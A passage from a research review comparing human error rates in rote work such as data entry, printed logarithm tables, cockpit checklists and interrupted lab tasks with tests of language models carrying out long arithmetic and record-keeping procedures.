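Fields vary in length, so some researchers count single actions. Panko gives an error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions such as typing or pointing to a cell. The pooled rate for single entry happens to fall within this range, but at these rates per digit, 2% to 5% of ten-digit fields would contain an error. Clinical fields probably contain fewer errors than this because many hold a single code or tick, and because clerks correct some errors as they type.

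Panko puts the error rate for formulas at 2% to 5%. In 14 laboratory studies covered by a later review, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), 967 people built spreadsheets on their own and got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. Inspectors of three spreadsheets in actual use reported rates of 1.2% to 2.5%. Programmers have similar rates, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of software inspections. The inspectors' figures count only the errors they found, so the true rates were higher.

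A person writing a spreadsheet formula has to work out which quantities to combine and how before typing or pointing at cells. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were in logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. In another, participants had to turn a sentence about crews of two working three eight-hour days into a calculation. Many left out the size of the crew, the number of days or the number of hours, and omissions made up 53% of the errors, against 3% for mechanical ones. Panko attributes these omissions to overloaded memory and classes them as lapses, but the participants also had to recognise that all three numbers belonged in the formula. If they had been given a form with a box for each number, they would not have had to make that decision, and the task would have been close to rote.

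The mechanical errors alone are a better guide to rote work. If they made up between 3% and 23% of the errors in all 14 laboratory studies, they affected roughly 0.1% to 0.9% of cells. Panko's range for mechanical actions falls within that range. A model that gets 3% of prescribed additions wrong looks about as accurate as a person writing formulas, but writing formulas is harder.

### Printed tables of calculations

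Before electronic computers, people calculated tables of logarithms and other functions by hand. Much of this work was repeated addition by a fixed method, so it is the closest historical counterpart to a model keeping a running total.

The best-known count of errors in these tables comes from Dionysius Lardner, a lecturer who was promoting Charles Babbage's plan for a calculating machine. For *The Calculating Engine* (1834), he took 40 volumes at random from a private library and found more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in their lists of corrections. He did not say how many entries the volumes contained. His closest figure to a denominator was an estimate that the library's 140 volumes held over 16,000 square feet of printed figures.

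The historian Doron Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, objects that Lardner ignored that tables were corrected over decades and sometimes centuries of use. Lardner had also based the article on popular lectures, where he dwelt on errors because his hosts thought the mathematics too hard for the audience. The 3,700 errors were real, but we cannot derive an error rate from them.

Lardner reports about 40 errors on one recomputed page of a multiplication table by Charles Hutton, and *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943) lists at least 53 wrong last digits on one page of a 1940 statistics textbook. Neither count comes with the number of entries on the page, and a page that attracts a critic's attention may have more errors than its neighbours.

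Recomputing a whole stretch of a table gives an error rate, because the number of entries checked is known. In *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874), Edward Sang compared his own calculations with 10,000 consecutive logarithms that Adrian Vlacq had published in 1628. He found 42 errors, or 0.42% of entries. Forty were in the last of the ten decimal places. Sang had expected such errors because Vlacq had saved labour by working to only 12 places, which left the tenth unreliable. Some of the 40 could therefore be errors in the plan, made by correctly following a method that was not precise enough. The other two were misprints, such as 646 for 626, and amount to 0.02% of entries, or 0.002% of digits.

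Peter Monta checked an even older table, the first that Henry Briggs published, which appeared in 1617 and gives 1,000 logarithms to 14 decimal places. Monta typed in all 14,000 digits and compared them with values from software. Five entries (0.5%) were wrong by clearly more than rounding would explain, the worst by three units in the last place. Briggs seems to have carried one of these errors into another entry when he found the logarithm of 478 by adding the logarithm of 2 to his wrong value for the logarithm of 239. His addition was correct, so scoring each step separately, as in the running-total task, gives four errors rather than five.

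Monta also noticed that small inaccuracies increase through the second half of the table. Monta's explanation is that Briggs derived the later values from earlier ones, so their inaccuracies accumulated. If so, the increase is not evidence that Briggs was getting tired.

Repeated checking could bring the rate much lower. The table of logarithms Babbage published in 1827 ran from 1 to 108,000. According to Lardner, readers compared the proofs number by number with several earlier tables, and still found 32 errors in the last sheets they read before the printer cast the pages as metal plates. Further comparisons found eight more errors on the plates, or about 0.007% of entries.

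The website History of Information reports that nobody found any more errors after the 1831 edition, but Roegel, who has reconstructed the table, notes many wrong final digits beyond 100,000. The checkers had concentrated on the main table, and a list of constants at the back also contained numerous errors, most of which were never corrected.

For a huge set of French tables, Gaspard de Prony had a few mathematicians prepare the formulas and nearly 100 human computers do the arithmetic. Lardner reports that the computers who made the fewest errors were those who understood nothing beyond addition. He gives no figures, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that understanding a calculation and executing it reliably are different abilities.

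Modern rates for arithmetic on paper are harder to establish. Panko's 2016 review gives an error rate of 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, including calculating, writing and programming. This is higher than the rates for Briggs's and Vlacq's tables, even though one logarithm could take several operations. The difference must be partly because the tables are finished products, whose makers had a chance to correct them and good reason to take care.

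### Checklists in the cockpit

Airline pilots use several checklists on every flight. One pilot reads out an item, such as "landing gear", and the other checks it and gives a set response. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, himself an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit and noted every deviation he saw from the airline's written procedures. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring the aircraft and 314 involved operating it. The total is close to a raw count because it includes the 18% of deviations that someone later corrected.

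| Checklist deviation | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting the controls while reading the list, instead of setting them first and then checking | 48 |
| Responding without looking, before looking, or wrongly after looking | 43 |
| Omitting an item, or giving a badly worded or incomplete response | 42 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Reciting the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Failing to call for the checklist | 13 |

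Pilots normally set the controls in a fixed order and then use a shorter checklist to confirm the most important ones. In the most common deviation, pilots go straight to the checklist and miss everything that is not on it. Many of these 48 cases were probably habits rather than slips. Dismukes and Berman did not try to separate accidental deviations from deliberate ones, but they noticed that crews at one airline usually handled a particular checklist this way.

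The 42 omitted items and faulty responses are the closest equivalent to errors in a rote procedure, although some are trivial, such as saying "set" when the procedure called for a number. The 13 failures to call for a checklist also resemble lapses. In ten of these, the other pilot suggested running it.

Dismukes and Berman estimate that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%, but they count opportunities generously. A pilot can deviate on each checklist item in several ways, for example by not responding, using the wrong words or not looking, and they treat each way as a separate opportunity. One of the airlines had ten checklists with 197 challenges and responses in all. If every flight had that many, and each counted as one opportunity, the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be an error rate of 1.6%. Omitted items and faulty responses alone averaged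 0.7 per flight, or about 0.4% of the 197. This is lower than the engineering handbook's 1% for omissions from a long list without check-off, but within its range.

Pilots did worse when they had to remember something without a list in front of them. In 137 cases, more than two per flight, the monitoring pilot failed to announce that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, or did so only after an automatic chime. No printed card prompts the pilot to make this short callout at the right moment, whereas a model working through a numbered list always has the next item available.

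Checklist deviations were unevenly spread across flights. Two or fewer occurred on 52% of flights, compared with about 37% expected if every flight had the same underlying rate, and the worst flight had 13. Crews who deviated often before takeoff also tended to do so afterwards (correlation 0.54). Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations of all kinds, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Pilots in their first year in a position made no more deviations than their colleagues, although these airlines hired only experienced pilots.

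Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could measure how reliably he noticed deviations. He used the direction of the pilots' heads to judge whether they had looked at an instrument. The pilots also knew he was there, which may have made them more careful.

Accident and incident records show that crews forget tasks, but they don't give an error rate, because they count accidents and reports rather than flights or checklist items. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found memory failures in 75 of 1,299 incident reports, or about 6%. Most lapses never reach such records. On the 31 flights whose outcomes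 Dismukes and Berman examined in detail, 89% of the deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard.

### Rates by task and unit

| Task | Unit | Error rate | Had a second person corrected the work? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying ticked answers | Question | 0.17% | No | Paulsen and colleagues |
| Copying handwritten ratings | Number | 2% (two errors) | No | Paulsen and colleagues |
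| Copying forms, single entry | Field | 0.29% | Sometimes | Garza and colleagues |
| Copying forms, double entry | Field | 0.14% | Yes | Garza and colleagues |
| Copying forms at four West African sites | Variable | 0.015% to 2.12% | No | Shaffer and colleagues |
| Abstracting medical records | Field | 6.57% | Sometimes | Garza and colleagues |
| Abstracting with detailed guidelines | Field | 1.04% to 2.57% | No | Garza and colleagues |
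| Typing and pointing | Action | 0.2% to 0.5% | Unclear | Panko |
| Writing spreadsheet formulas | Cell | 3.9% | No | Panko |
| Vlacq's logarithms | Entry | 0.42%, including 0.02% misprints | Unclear | Sang |
| Briggs's logarithms | Entry | 0.5% | Unclear | Monta |
| Cockpit checklists, items omitted or answered wrongly | Challenge or response | About 0.4% | No | Dismukes and Berman |

For nearly rote work, most of these error rates are between about 0.1% and 1%. The rates differ far more between the best and worst West African sites than between single and double entry, so knowing where people worked may be more useful than knowing which method they used.

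Counting rules alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more, according to Garza and colleagues. In the study of newborns, for example, the error rate was 1.04% of all fields, or 2.57% of the fields that contained something. If both rates are based on the same errors, about 60% of the fields were empty. Leaving a blank field blank is a correct but easy step, so a form with many blanks makes any worker look accurate. Researchers also differ on whether a date that is off by a day is an error, and on whether a value that the software copies to several places counts as one field or several.

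Motivation must matter, but none of these studies isolates it. Sang mentions a small five-place table by the astronomer Lalande, in which nobody had found an error after 70 years and many thousands of copies. He concluded that a faultless table was a matter of time, care and expense. Panko cites the engineering handbook's estimate that very low stress doubles the error rate, so the dullest work may not be the most accurate. Panko also reports that novices make up to about twice as many errors as experienced workers, but that rates hardly fall after the first six months or so.

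The counts are even less informative about fatigue. Dismukes and Berman found no correlation between the number of deviations and flight length, but half of the flights lasted 1.3 hours or less. The clerical studies give one error rate for a whole database and do not record the order in which clerks typed the fields, so, like the handbook's averages, they cannot show whether people make more errors as a long task goes on.

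All of the rates also leave out errors that the checkers missed. Three or more of Prony's computers, working separately, sometimes returned the same wrong number. In one star catalogue, two people independently calculated the same wrong position for a star, a third examined the catalogue without noticing, and a fourth suspected an error but made the same one on his first attempt. Copying hides errors even more effectively. Lardner describes six errors in Vlacq's table that reappeared in 13 sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in another printed in Chinese. Comparing those tables with each other would not have revealed the errors.

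A count of a clerk's errors usually includes only those that another person or another copy of the data happened to expose. A program that checks a model's running total can calculate every correct answer, so its count includes all of the model's errors.

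## Laboratory experiments on skipped and repeated steps

A laboratory can count a person's errors just as completely, because a computer can compare every response with the correct one. It is harder to get people to make enough errors to analyse. Reason dealt with this by asking people to keep diaries of their slips over long periods, and other researchers studied neurological patients who have trouble with everyday routines. Neither method yields an error rate for healthy workers, because diaries leave out the steps that went right and patients may err differently from other people.

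Psychologists have designed tasks that provoke errors in healthy people, usually by interrupting them, giving them something else to remember, or removing any on-screen sign of their progress. As Swain cautioned, error rates from such tasks are poor estimates for ordinary work. The tasks provide better evidence of which errors people make and when.

### The UNRAVEL task

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) describes a task whose steps follow the letters of the word UNRAVEL, so anyone who can spell the word knows their order. The screen shows a letter and a digit, one inside a box and the other just above or below it. One character is underlined or in italics, and one is red or yellow. Each letter of UNRAVEL stands for a question about the display, and the participant answers by pressing one of two keys. The last column gives the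 correct keys for a display with a red, underlined 9 inside the box and a plain B below it.

| Step | Question | Keys | Correct key in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Is a character underlined or in italics? | u or i | u |
| N | Is the letter near to or far from the start of the alphabet? | n or f | n |
| R | Is the coloured character red or yellow? | r or y | r |
| A | Is the character outside the box above or below it? | a or b | b |
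| V | Is the letter a vowel or a consonant? | v or c | c |
| E | Is the digit even or odd? | e or o | o |
| L | Is the digit less than or more than 5? | l or m | m |

After each key press, a new pair of characters appears and the participant goes on to the next question, returning to U after L. Participants could answer any of the seven questions from any display, and nothing on the screen shows which one is due. A sheet beside the computer lists the rules, but participants have to remember their place in the sequence.

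Each of the 14 keys belongs to only one question, so a key press shows which step the participant was trying to do. A participant who presses *v* right after answering N has skipped R and A, which is a sequence error. If they instead press *y* when the character is red, they are at the right step but have answered it wrongly. Altmann and colleagues score each step against the one before it, so a participant who skips a step and then continues in order has made one error.

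Interruptions come every six steps on average. The gap is three steps plus a random number that averages three, which makes the timing hard to predict. At each interruption, a string of characters appears, and the participant types it into a box, presses Return and tries to pick up the sequence where they left off. The 300 participants were students, and each did about 264 steps in half an hour. In the first experiment, 100 students typed four letters at each interruption and another 100 typed four digits. In the second, 100 students typed only two letters.

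| Average interruption | Sequence errors on the first step afterwards | Sequence errors on the next four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The shorter interruption took about as long as one step of the task but still doubled the error rate. In both experiments, the effect lasted only one step. It made no difference whether students typed letters or digits.

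Only about one step in six follows an interruption, so the sequence error rates in the first experiment average about 2.5% of all steps. Nearly three quarters of these errors would have happened without the interruptions. Even at the baseline rate of 1.8%, if errors are independent, a student has an even chance of completing only 38 steps without a sequence error, or between five and six times round the loop.

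The experimenters partly determined these error rates through their feedback, so the rates don't estimate how accurate people are when working carefully. After each block of about 66 steps, students received a score for how often both the step and the answer were right. If the score was above 90%, the experimenters told them to go faster. If it was below 70%, the experimenters told them to be more accurate and left that block out of the analysis. The comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted steps is more reliable because both come from the same blocks. Individual students' sequence error rates ranged from 0% to 18% in the first experiment and from 0% to 12% in the second.

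### Losing one's place and getting a step wrong

Interruptions increased only the errors that depend on remembering the previous step. When students were at the right step, they pressed the wrong key no more often just after an interruption than later. If the interruption had simply left them flustered or inattentive, both kinds of error should have increased.

Students took longer to decide whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet than whether a character was red, and they answered the letter question wrong more often, but they lost their place about equally often at the two steps. Altmann and colleagues conclude that keeping one's place is relatively independent of performing the steps. Sequence errors did vary with position, and students made more of them in the middle of the word than at its ends.

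If these abilities are separate, testing a worker on single steps cannot show how well they will keep their place. A clerk who types every digit correctly can still skip a line, and a model that gets every addition right when given one at a time may still skip one in a long series.

Most sequence errors were off by one step. These were more common than two-step errors both forward and backward, in both experiments, and with or without an interruption. During uninterrupted work, students were more likely to skip one step than to repeat the one they had just done. After a 4.4-second interruption, they were more likely to repeat a step than to skip one, but the difference was not reliable after the shorter interruption.

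The students hardly slowed down when they resumed, so an observer would have seen little hesitation. They took 3.0 seconds on the first step after the longer interruption, compared with 2.7 seconds on later steps. The shorter interruption caused no measurable delay.

### Forgetting the last step

Some steps are much easier to forget than others. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, studied the *post-completion error*, in which someone achieves the main goal of a task and then forgets a remaining step. Their example is taking the cash from a machine and leaving the bank card behind.

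Participants in Byrne and Bovair's experiments played a computer game in which they followed a fixed procedure to destroy enemy ships. They had to switch on a tracking device before firing and switch it off after destroying the ship. Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, report that participants forgot to switch it off on 13 of 140 occasions, or 9.3%, when they had nothing else to remember. In a further experiment, some participants also had to recall letters while they played. People with a high memory capacity and no extra task made the error about 15% of the time, while people with a low capacity and the extra task made it about 75% of the time. Byrne and Bovair suggest that because working memory is limited, people tend to forget the remaining step once the main goal is complete.

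Li and colleagues used a different task to test whether interruptions have the same effect. Participants ran a simulated doughnut machine with five compartments. They had to select each compartment in a fixed sequence and enter the details of the order. When the doughnuts were finished, they had to clean the machine before turning to a second computer to collect another order. On some orders, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted them, either just before the cleaning step or earlier. The table gives error rates for the 31 participants included in the analysis.

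| Error | Straight after an interruption | Later after an interruption | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting the final cleaning | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Going to the wrong compartment | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Using the right compartment without selecting it first | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

As in UNRAVEL, an interruption mainly affected the step immediately after it. But even without an interruption, participants omitted the cleaning about 14 times as often as they used a compartment out of order. The engineering handbook gives every item on a list the same chance of omission, so its estimates would not reflect this difference.

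Interruptions did not increase the errors in the last row. Li and colleagues suggest that each step in the main sequence prompts the next, whereas selecting a compartment is an extra requirement of the machine that people have to recall separately. The row leaves out the first compartment because no interruption could come before it. Participants forgot to select that compartment on about a third of all orders, which Li and colleagues did not expect and could not fully explain.

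In a second experiment, the machine needed cleaning on only a third of orders, and participants saw a notice at the start of those orders. They forgot to clean the machine 23.5% of the time without an interruption and 41.2% of the time straight after one. They also cleaned it on 11% of the orders that did not call for it. The conditional step therefore caused both omissions and unnecessary cleaning, although participants had to remember only one fact from the start of the order.

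Ignorance is unlikely to explain these omissions. In an earlier study, *Post-completion errors in problem solving* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2005), participants solved river-crossing puzzles in their heads, and some puzzles ended with an instruction to send the boat back. During training, 33 of the 36 participants rated this kind of step as very important, but participants still left it out 45% of the time. Solving puzzles is not rote work, so this rate can't serve as a baseline, but the result shows that people can forget a step they know about and consider important.

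Reminders help if they come at the right moment. In the same puzzles, participants who chose each move from a menu that included the boat made the error 32% of the time, compared with 59% for those who typed their moves. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chung and Byrne with the spaceship game, in which a moving signal just before the last step eliminated the error. A static signal that appeared earlier had no reliable effect.

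### Why people lose their place

According to the *memory for goals* theory, each completed step leaves a memory that fades with time, and a person continues by recalling the strongest of these memories and doing the step that follows it. Altmann and Trafton (2015) worked out the details for UNRAVEL in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*. A student who has just answered R should recall R and go on to A. But the strength of each memory fluctuates at random, so the slightly older memory of N is occasionally stronger. The student then recalls N and answers R again.

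Skips have a different cause in this theory. The student correctly recalls R, which strongly activates A but also weakly activates the steps after A, including V. If V happens to be more active than A at that moment, the student does V and skips A.

The theory predicts that errors will fall close to the correct step, and that the most common error after an interruption will be to repeat the step just completed. Trafton, Altmann and Ratwani tested this in *A memory for goals model of sequence errors* with 15 students who filled orders for ships on a screen that kept no record of their progress. Students made errors on 0.9% of steps in uninterrupted orders and on 9.3% of steps immediately after an interruption in which they did addition for 15 seconds. Repeating the step just completed made up 63.5% of the errors. Only 11 of the students made any errors, so the exact share is uncertain, but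 the direction agrees with the results after the longer interruptions in UNRAVEL.

Fading cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2.8-second interruption lasts no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and Trafton also found that inserting a one-second blank screen after about half of the steps reduced sequence errors by about a seventh. This result conflicts more directly with fading, because the newest memory should fade fastest during the pause, which would bring it closer in strength to the one before and cause more repeats. Altmann and Trafton now propose that a memory fades little or not at all while a person is attending to it. A blank screen leaves attention on the last step, but typing a string of letters draws it away.

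People also try to keep their place during interruptions. Of the 150 students in that experiment, 125 reported repeating something to themselves while interrupted, usually the step they had just done or the next one. These students expected to be interrupted every few steps. Altmann and Trafton think interruptions would be more disruptive where they are rarer and people are not ready for them.

A rival theory, developed by Cooper and Shallice from earlier work on slips, does not require memory of each completed step. It describes a routine as *schemas*, or stored patterns of action, that compete for control. Larger routines and objects in view activate particular schemas, and a schema takes over when its activation is high enough. A person skips a step if its schema stays too weak, and repeats one if its schema fails to switch off in time. Lack of attention makes both errors more likely.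 Trafton and colleagues object that the model marks each goal as done when it is complete, so it cannot explain why someone would add sugar to a cup of coffee, then cream, then sugar again. They also say it makes no strong prediction about which sequence errors are most common.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, dispense with separate goals and schemas. They trained a *recurrent network*, a program whose internal state at each step feeds into the next, to make coffee. That state is the network's only record of what it has done. When they disturbed it slightly, the network made errors like the everyday slips of distracted people, and when they disturbed it severely, the network's behaviour became disorganised.

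The network predicts that an interruption does most harm midway through a subtask. A person adding cream makes the same motions whether or not the sugar is already in, so halfway through, the network only weakly represents whether it is. An interruption at that point should destroy the information, although the error will appear only later, when the person chooses what to do next. Norman and Reason had argued that people need to pay special attention at the moment of choosing, which suggests that an interruption just before the choice would be worse.

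Botvinick's laboratory had 22 students make instant coffee, 50 cups per session. The students had to vary the order of cream and sugar. On four cups out of five, an experimenter stopped them to do a subtraction problem, either between pouring in an ingredient and stirring it or just as they finished stirring. The errors of interest were adding an ingredient twice or leaving one out.

Students made no such errors on about 270 uninterrupted cups. They made them on 0.9% of cups when the interruption came at the end of adding an ingredient and on 4.0% when it came in the middle, as the network predicted. But there were only 23 errors in total, and five of those were reaches that the student abandoned. Finding no errors on the uninterrupted cups is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Altmann and Trafton cite the 4% as an example of how few errors people make on a familiar task,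 even when researchers interrupt them at the worst moment.

Other evidence goes against the network. In two experiments described in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, and their choices depended on more than how often steps had occurred together. The paper concludes that people use separate goals and actions arranged in a hierarchy, much as the schema theory holds.

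In *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection*, Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann (2015) try to explain all these errors with one model based on memory for goals and limited working memory. The model closely matches the pattern of skips and repeats among 300 students who did UNRAVEL with interruptions of about 13, 22 or 32 seconds. When they weren't interrupted, the students skipped steps about 1% of the time but did not reliably repeat them. According to *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, a similar model also reproduces the effect of memory load on Byrne and Bovair's participants.

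Tamborello and colleagues conclude that a post-completion error is an ordinary omission of a step that happens to be isolated from the rest of the task. Li and colleagues disagree, because the last step differs from the others in that the task already looks finished and a new one is waiting. The 14-fold difference in the doughnut task shows that these conditions affect the error rate, but they could do so by making an ordinary omission more likely, so the experiment doesn't settle whether post-completion errors are a separate kind of error.

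All these models produce errors by adding random noise to whatever keeps track of the person's place. Different mechanisms can therefore generate similar mixtures of skips and repeats.

### Whether errors increase with time on task

The clerical records could not show whether people get worse as a long task goes on. The laboratory evidence is limited, but most of it suggests that people make fewer errors as they go on. In the coffee study, 17 of the 23 errors came in the first half of the session. Li and colleagues report that post-completion errors became less frequent when Byrne and Davis had people play the spaceship game over several sessions. Praise, criticism and retraining reduced these errors no more than practice alone.

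Practice does not always make people less likely to skip a step. In a 1992 experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Lee had people buy and sell shares using a program with several windows. Participants sometimes looked something up in one window and then forgot to switch back before continuing. They made this error about as often when they were experienced as when they were new to the task.

Altmann and colleagues report no comparison of early and late blocks for UNRAVEL, but they show that the error rate stays level from the second to the fifth step after an interruption. The hazard rate, which is the chance of an error at the next step given none so far, therefore does not rise over those four steps. This matches the baseline formula's assumption, but four steps are a very small part of a 1,000-step procedure.

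Frequent interruptions might also hide a decline in performance. Altmann and colleagues cite Ariga and Lleras, who argue that people become habituated to a monotonous task and that a brief break restores their performance. If so, a student who stops every six steps may stay more alert than a clerk who types without a pause, even though each stop makes an error on the next step more likely.

Sinha and colleagues' remark that people typically improve with practice, whereas the models they tested got worse, therefore has some support over the length of an experiment. The UNRAVEL sessions lasted about 30 minutes and the coffee sessions about an hour, long enough for people to learn a routine but much shorter than a working day.

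## Tests of language models carrying out a given procedure

People in laboratory studies mostly made fewer errors as a session went on. Researchers test whether models do the same by giving them a complete procedure and checking the results with a program. Most of the models tested date from 2025 and the newest from early 2026, so the best models of late 2026 may have lower error rates.

### How earlier errors affect later ones

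In the simplest version of their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues gave a model one word per turn and had it reply with the new total without writing out any working. They tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All except the two smallest got the first total right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A worker with a constant 1% chance of error per turn would not reach that level until turn 69.

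Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This may be because the model has more text to read, or because that text contains the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop in accuracy when every earlier answer is correct must come from the length of the text. Any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors, because the length hasn't changed.

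The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect with an error-free history, but inserting errors into it made them less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. They also found it in tests where models take a series of actions, such as shopping on a simulated website.

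Self-conditioning cannot explain a model's first error, because the history before it contains no errors to imitate. The chance of finishing the whole task perfectly therefore depends only on the underlying error rate and any effect of length. Self-conditioning affects how many errors follow the first. A model that first goes wrong at turn 20 may make dozens more errors by turn 100, and an estimate based on its average error rate would then place the typical first error too early.

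### Writing out the working

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that developers train thinking models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning.

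Thinking does not protect every model from errors in the text it reads. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24. Some, including GPT-OSS-20B, did much worse than without a draft, even when they correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than before. The puzzle requires search, so it is not rote work, but the result is a reason to test other thinking models before assuming they are immune.

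Thinking also lets a model carry out far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up in one turn with a correct final sum at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer at once managed no more than six words, even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. All four date from 2025. This version of the task is more forgiving than the turn-by-turn one, because a model can correct itself before answering and can add the numbers in any order.

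Somewhat newer models also fail quickly when they can't write out their working. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the starting scores of three people and a list of gains, losses and transfers, then asked for one person's final score. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all had thinking turned off and had to reply with only the number, within 16 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Average accuracy was 44.4% after three updates and 0.8% after 100.

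On lists of three to seven updates, the models averaged 31.7% correct. When Hou and colleagues asked them to think step by step and put the answer on the last line, the average on the same lists rose to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models got all 60 lists right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from none right to all 60. Its initial low score was partly due to the format, since all its replies on the longer lists ran past the token limit.

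A clerk keeping a running total writes down each new total. Comparing that clerk with a model that has to do everything in one step would mostly measure the effect of being unable to write down intermediate results.

### Keeping a ledger

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, a task much like office work. The model received 400 records one at a time, each containing a code, two whole numbers and a random string. It had to reply to each with a line giving the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Thinking was off, and the model's replies, including any errors, stayed in its history. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

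Serval scored each part of the reply separately, and the results differed widely. On one machine, the model got the code or the sum wrong on 0.77% of the records that called for them. This rate was fairly steady over the 400 records, although the data would also fit a doubling after record 200. The model never miscounted the records in 8,000 replies on each machine, but it got worse at reporting duplicates as a run went on. On one machine, its chance of first making this error rose from 0.19% per record in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

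That increase may have come from the task getting harder, so it does not show that the model got worse at the same work. Some later duplicates repeated a code from 150 or 300 records earlier, which was impossible near the start. When a code came back after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, but by then it had many more codes to confuse them with. A clerk working from memory would face the same problem.

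When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the previously perfect count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. The added text had no detectable effect on codes and sums.

In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own counts soon after record 100, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two records. The model kept adding one correctly after the change, so the wrong entry caused no new counting errors. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history had a stronger effect, but their histories could contain many errors, and their task of looking up a number and adding it was harder than adding one.

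### Copying numbers through 196 steps

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, on MD5, a standard calculation that turns a text into a 32-character code. Separate programs did the arithmetic. The model had to call these programs 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next, rearranging them in each of 64 rounds. This is similar to the work of a clerk who copies figures from one form to the next. An error in any of the four numbers makes the final code wrong.

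When one company ran the model, 34 attempts reached an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 produced no answer, and nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls. Counting them all as failures would reduce the success rate to 20%, but some were development runs that the researchers had abandoned. When a second company ran the same model, only two of 73 attempts reached an answer, and both were wrong. How a company sets up a model can therefore matter as much as the model itself. Similarly, the West African sites had very different error rates even though they used the same forms and software.

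The model most often failed by putting the four numbers in the wrong order. It also skipped and repeated calls. In seven long runs, it jumped from round 39 to round 48. Each jump skipped eight rounds of three calls, so it counts as either one error or 24, depending on whether we count jumps or missed calls.

Pai and Xian found that the model needed access to its own earlier reasoning. If the software deleted the reasoning after each turn, runs usually collapsed within 12 to 24 calls. This seems to conflict with the running-total results, where deleting old reasoning may have protected the Qwen3 models. One difference is that a model keeping a running total has to remember only the last total, whereas in MD5 it has to keep its place in a cycle of calls and remember numbers from earlier calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because moving the same reasoning into the visible part of the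 reply did not help. How OpenAI trained this model to use its reasoning may also matter.

### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 arithmetic problems. It did not include commercial models such as GPT-5. In each problem, the model gets two starting numbers and a list of instructions, such as "S3 = S1 + S2", and must give the last value. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

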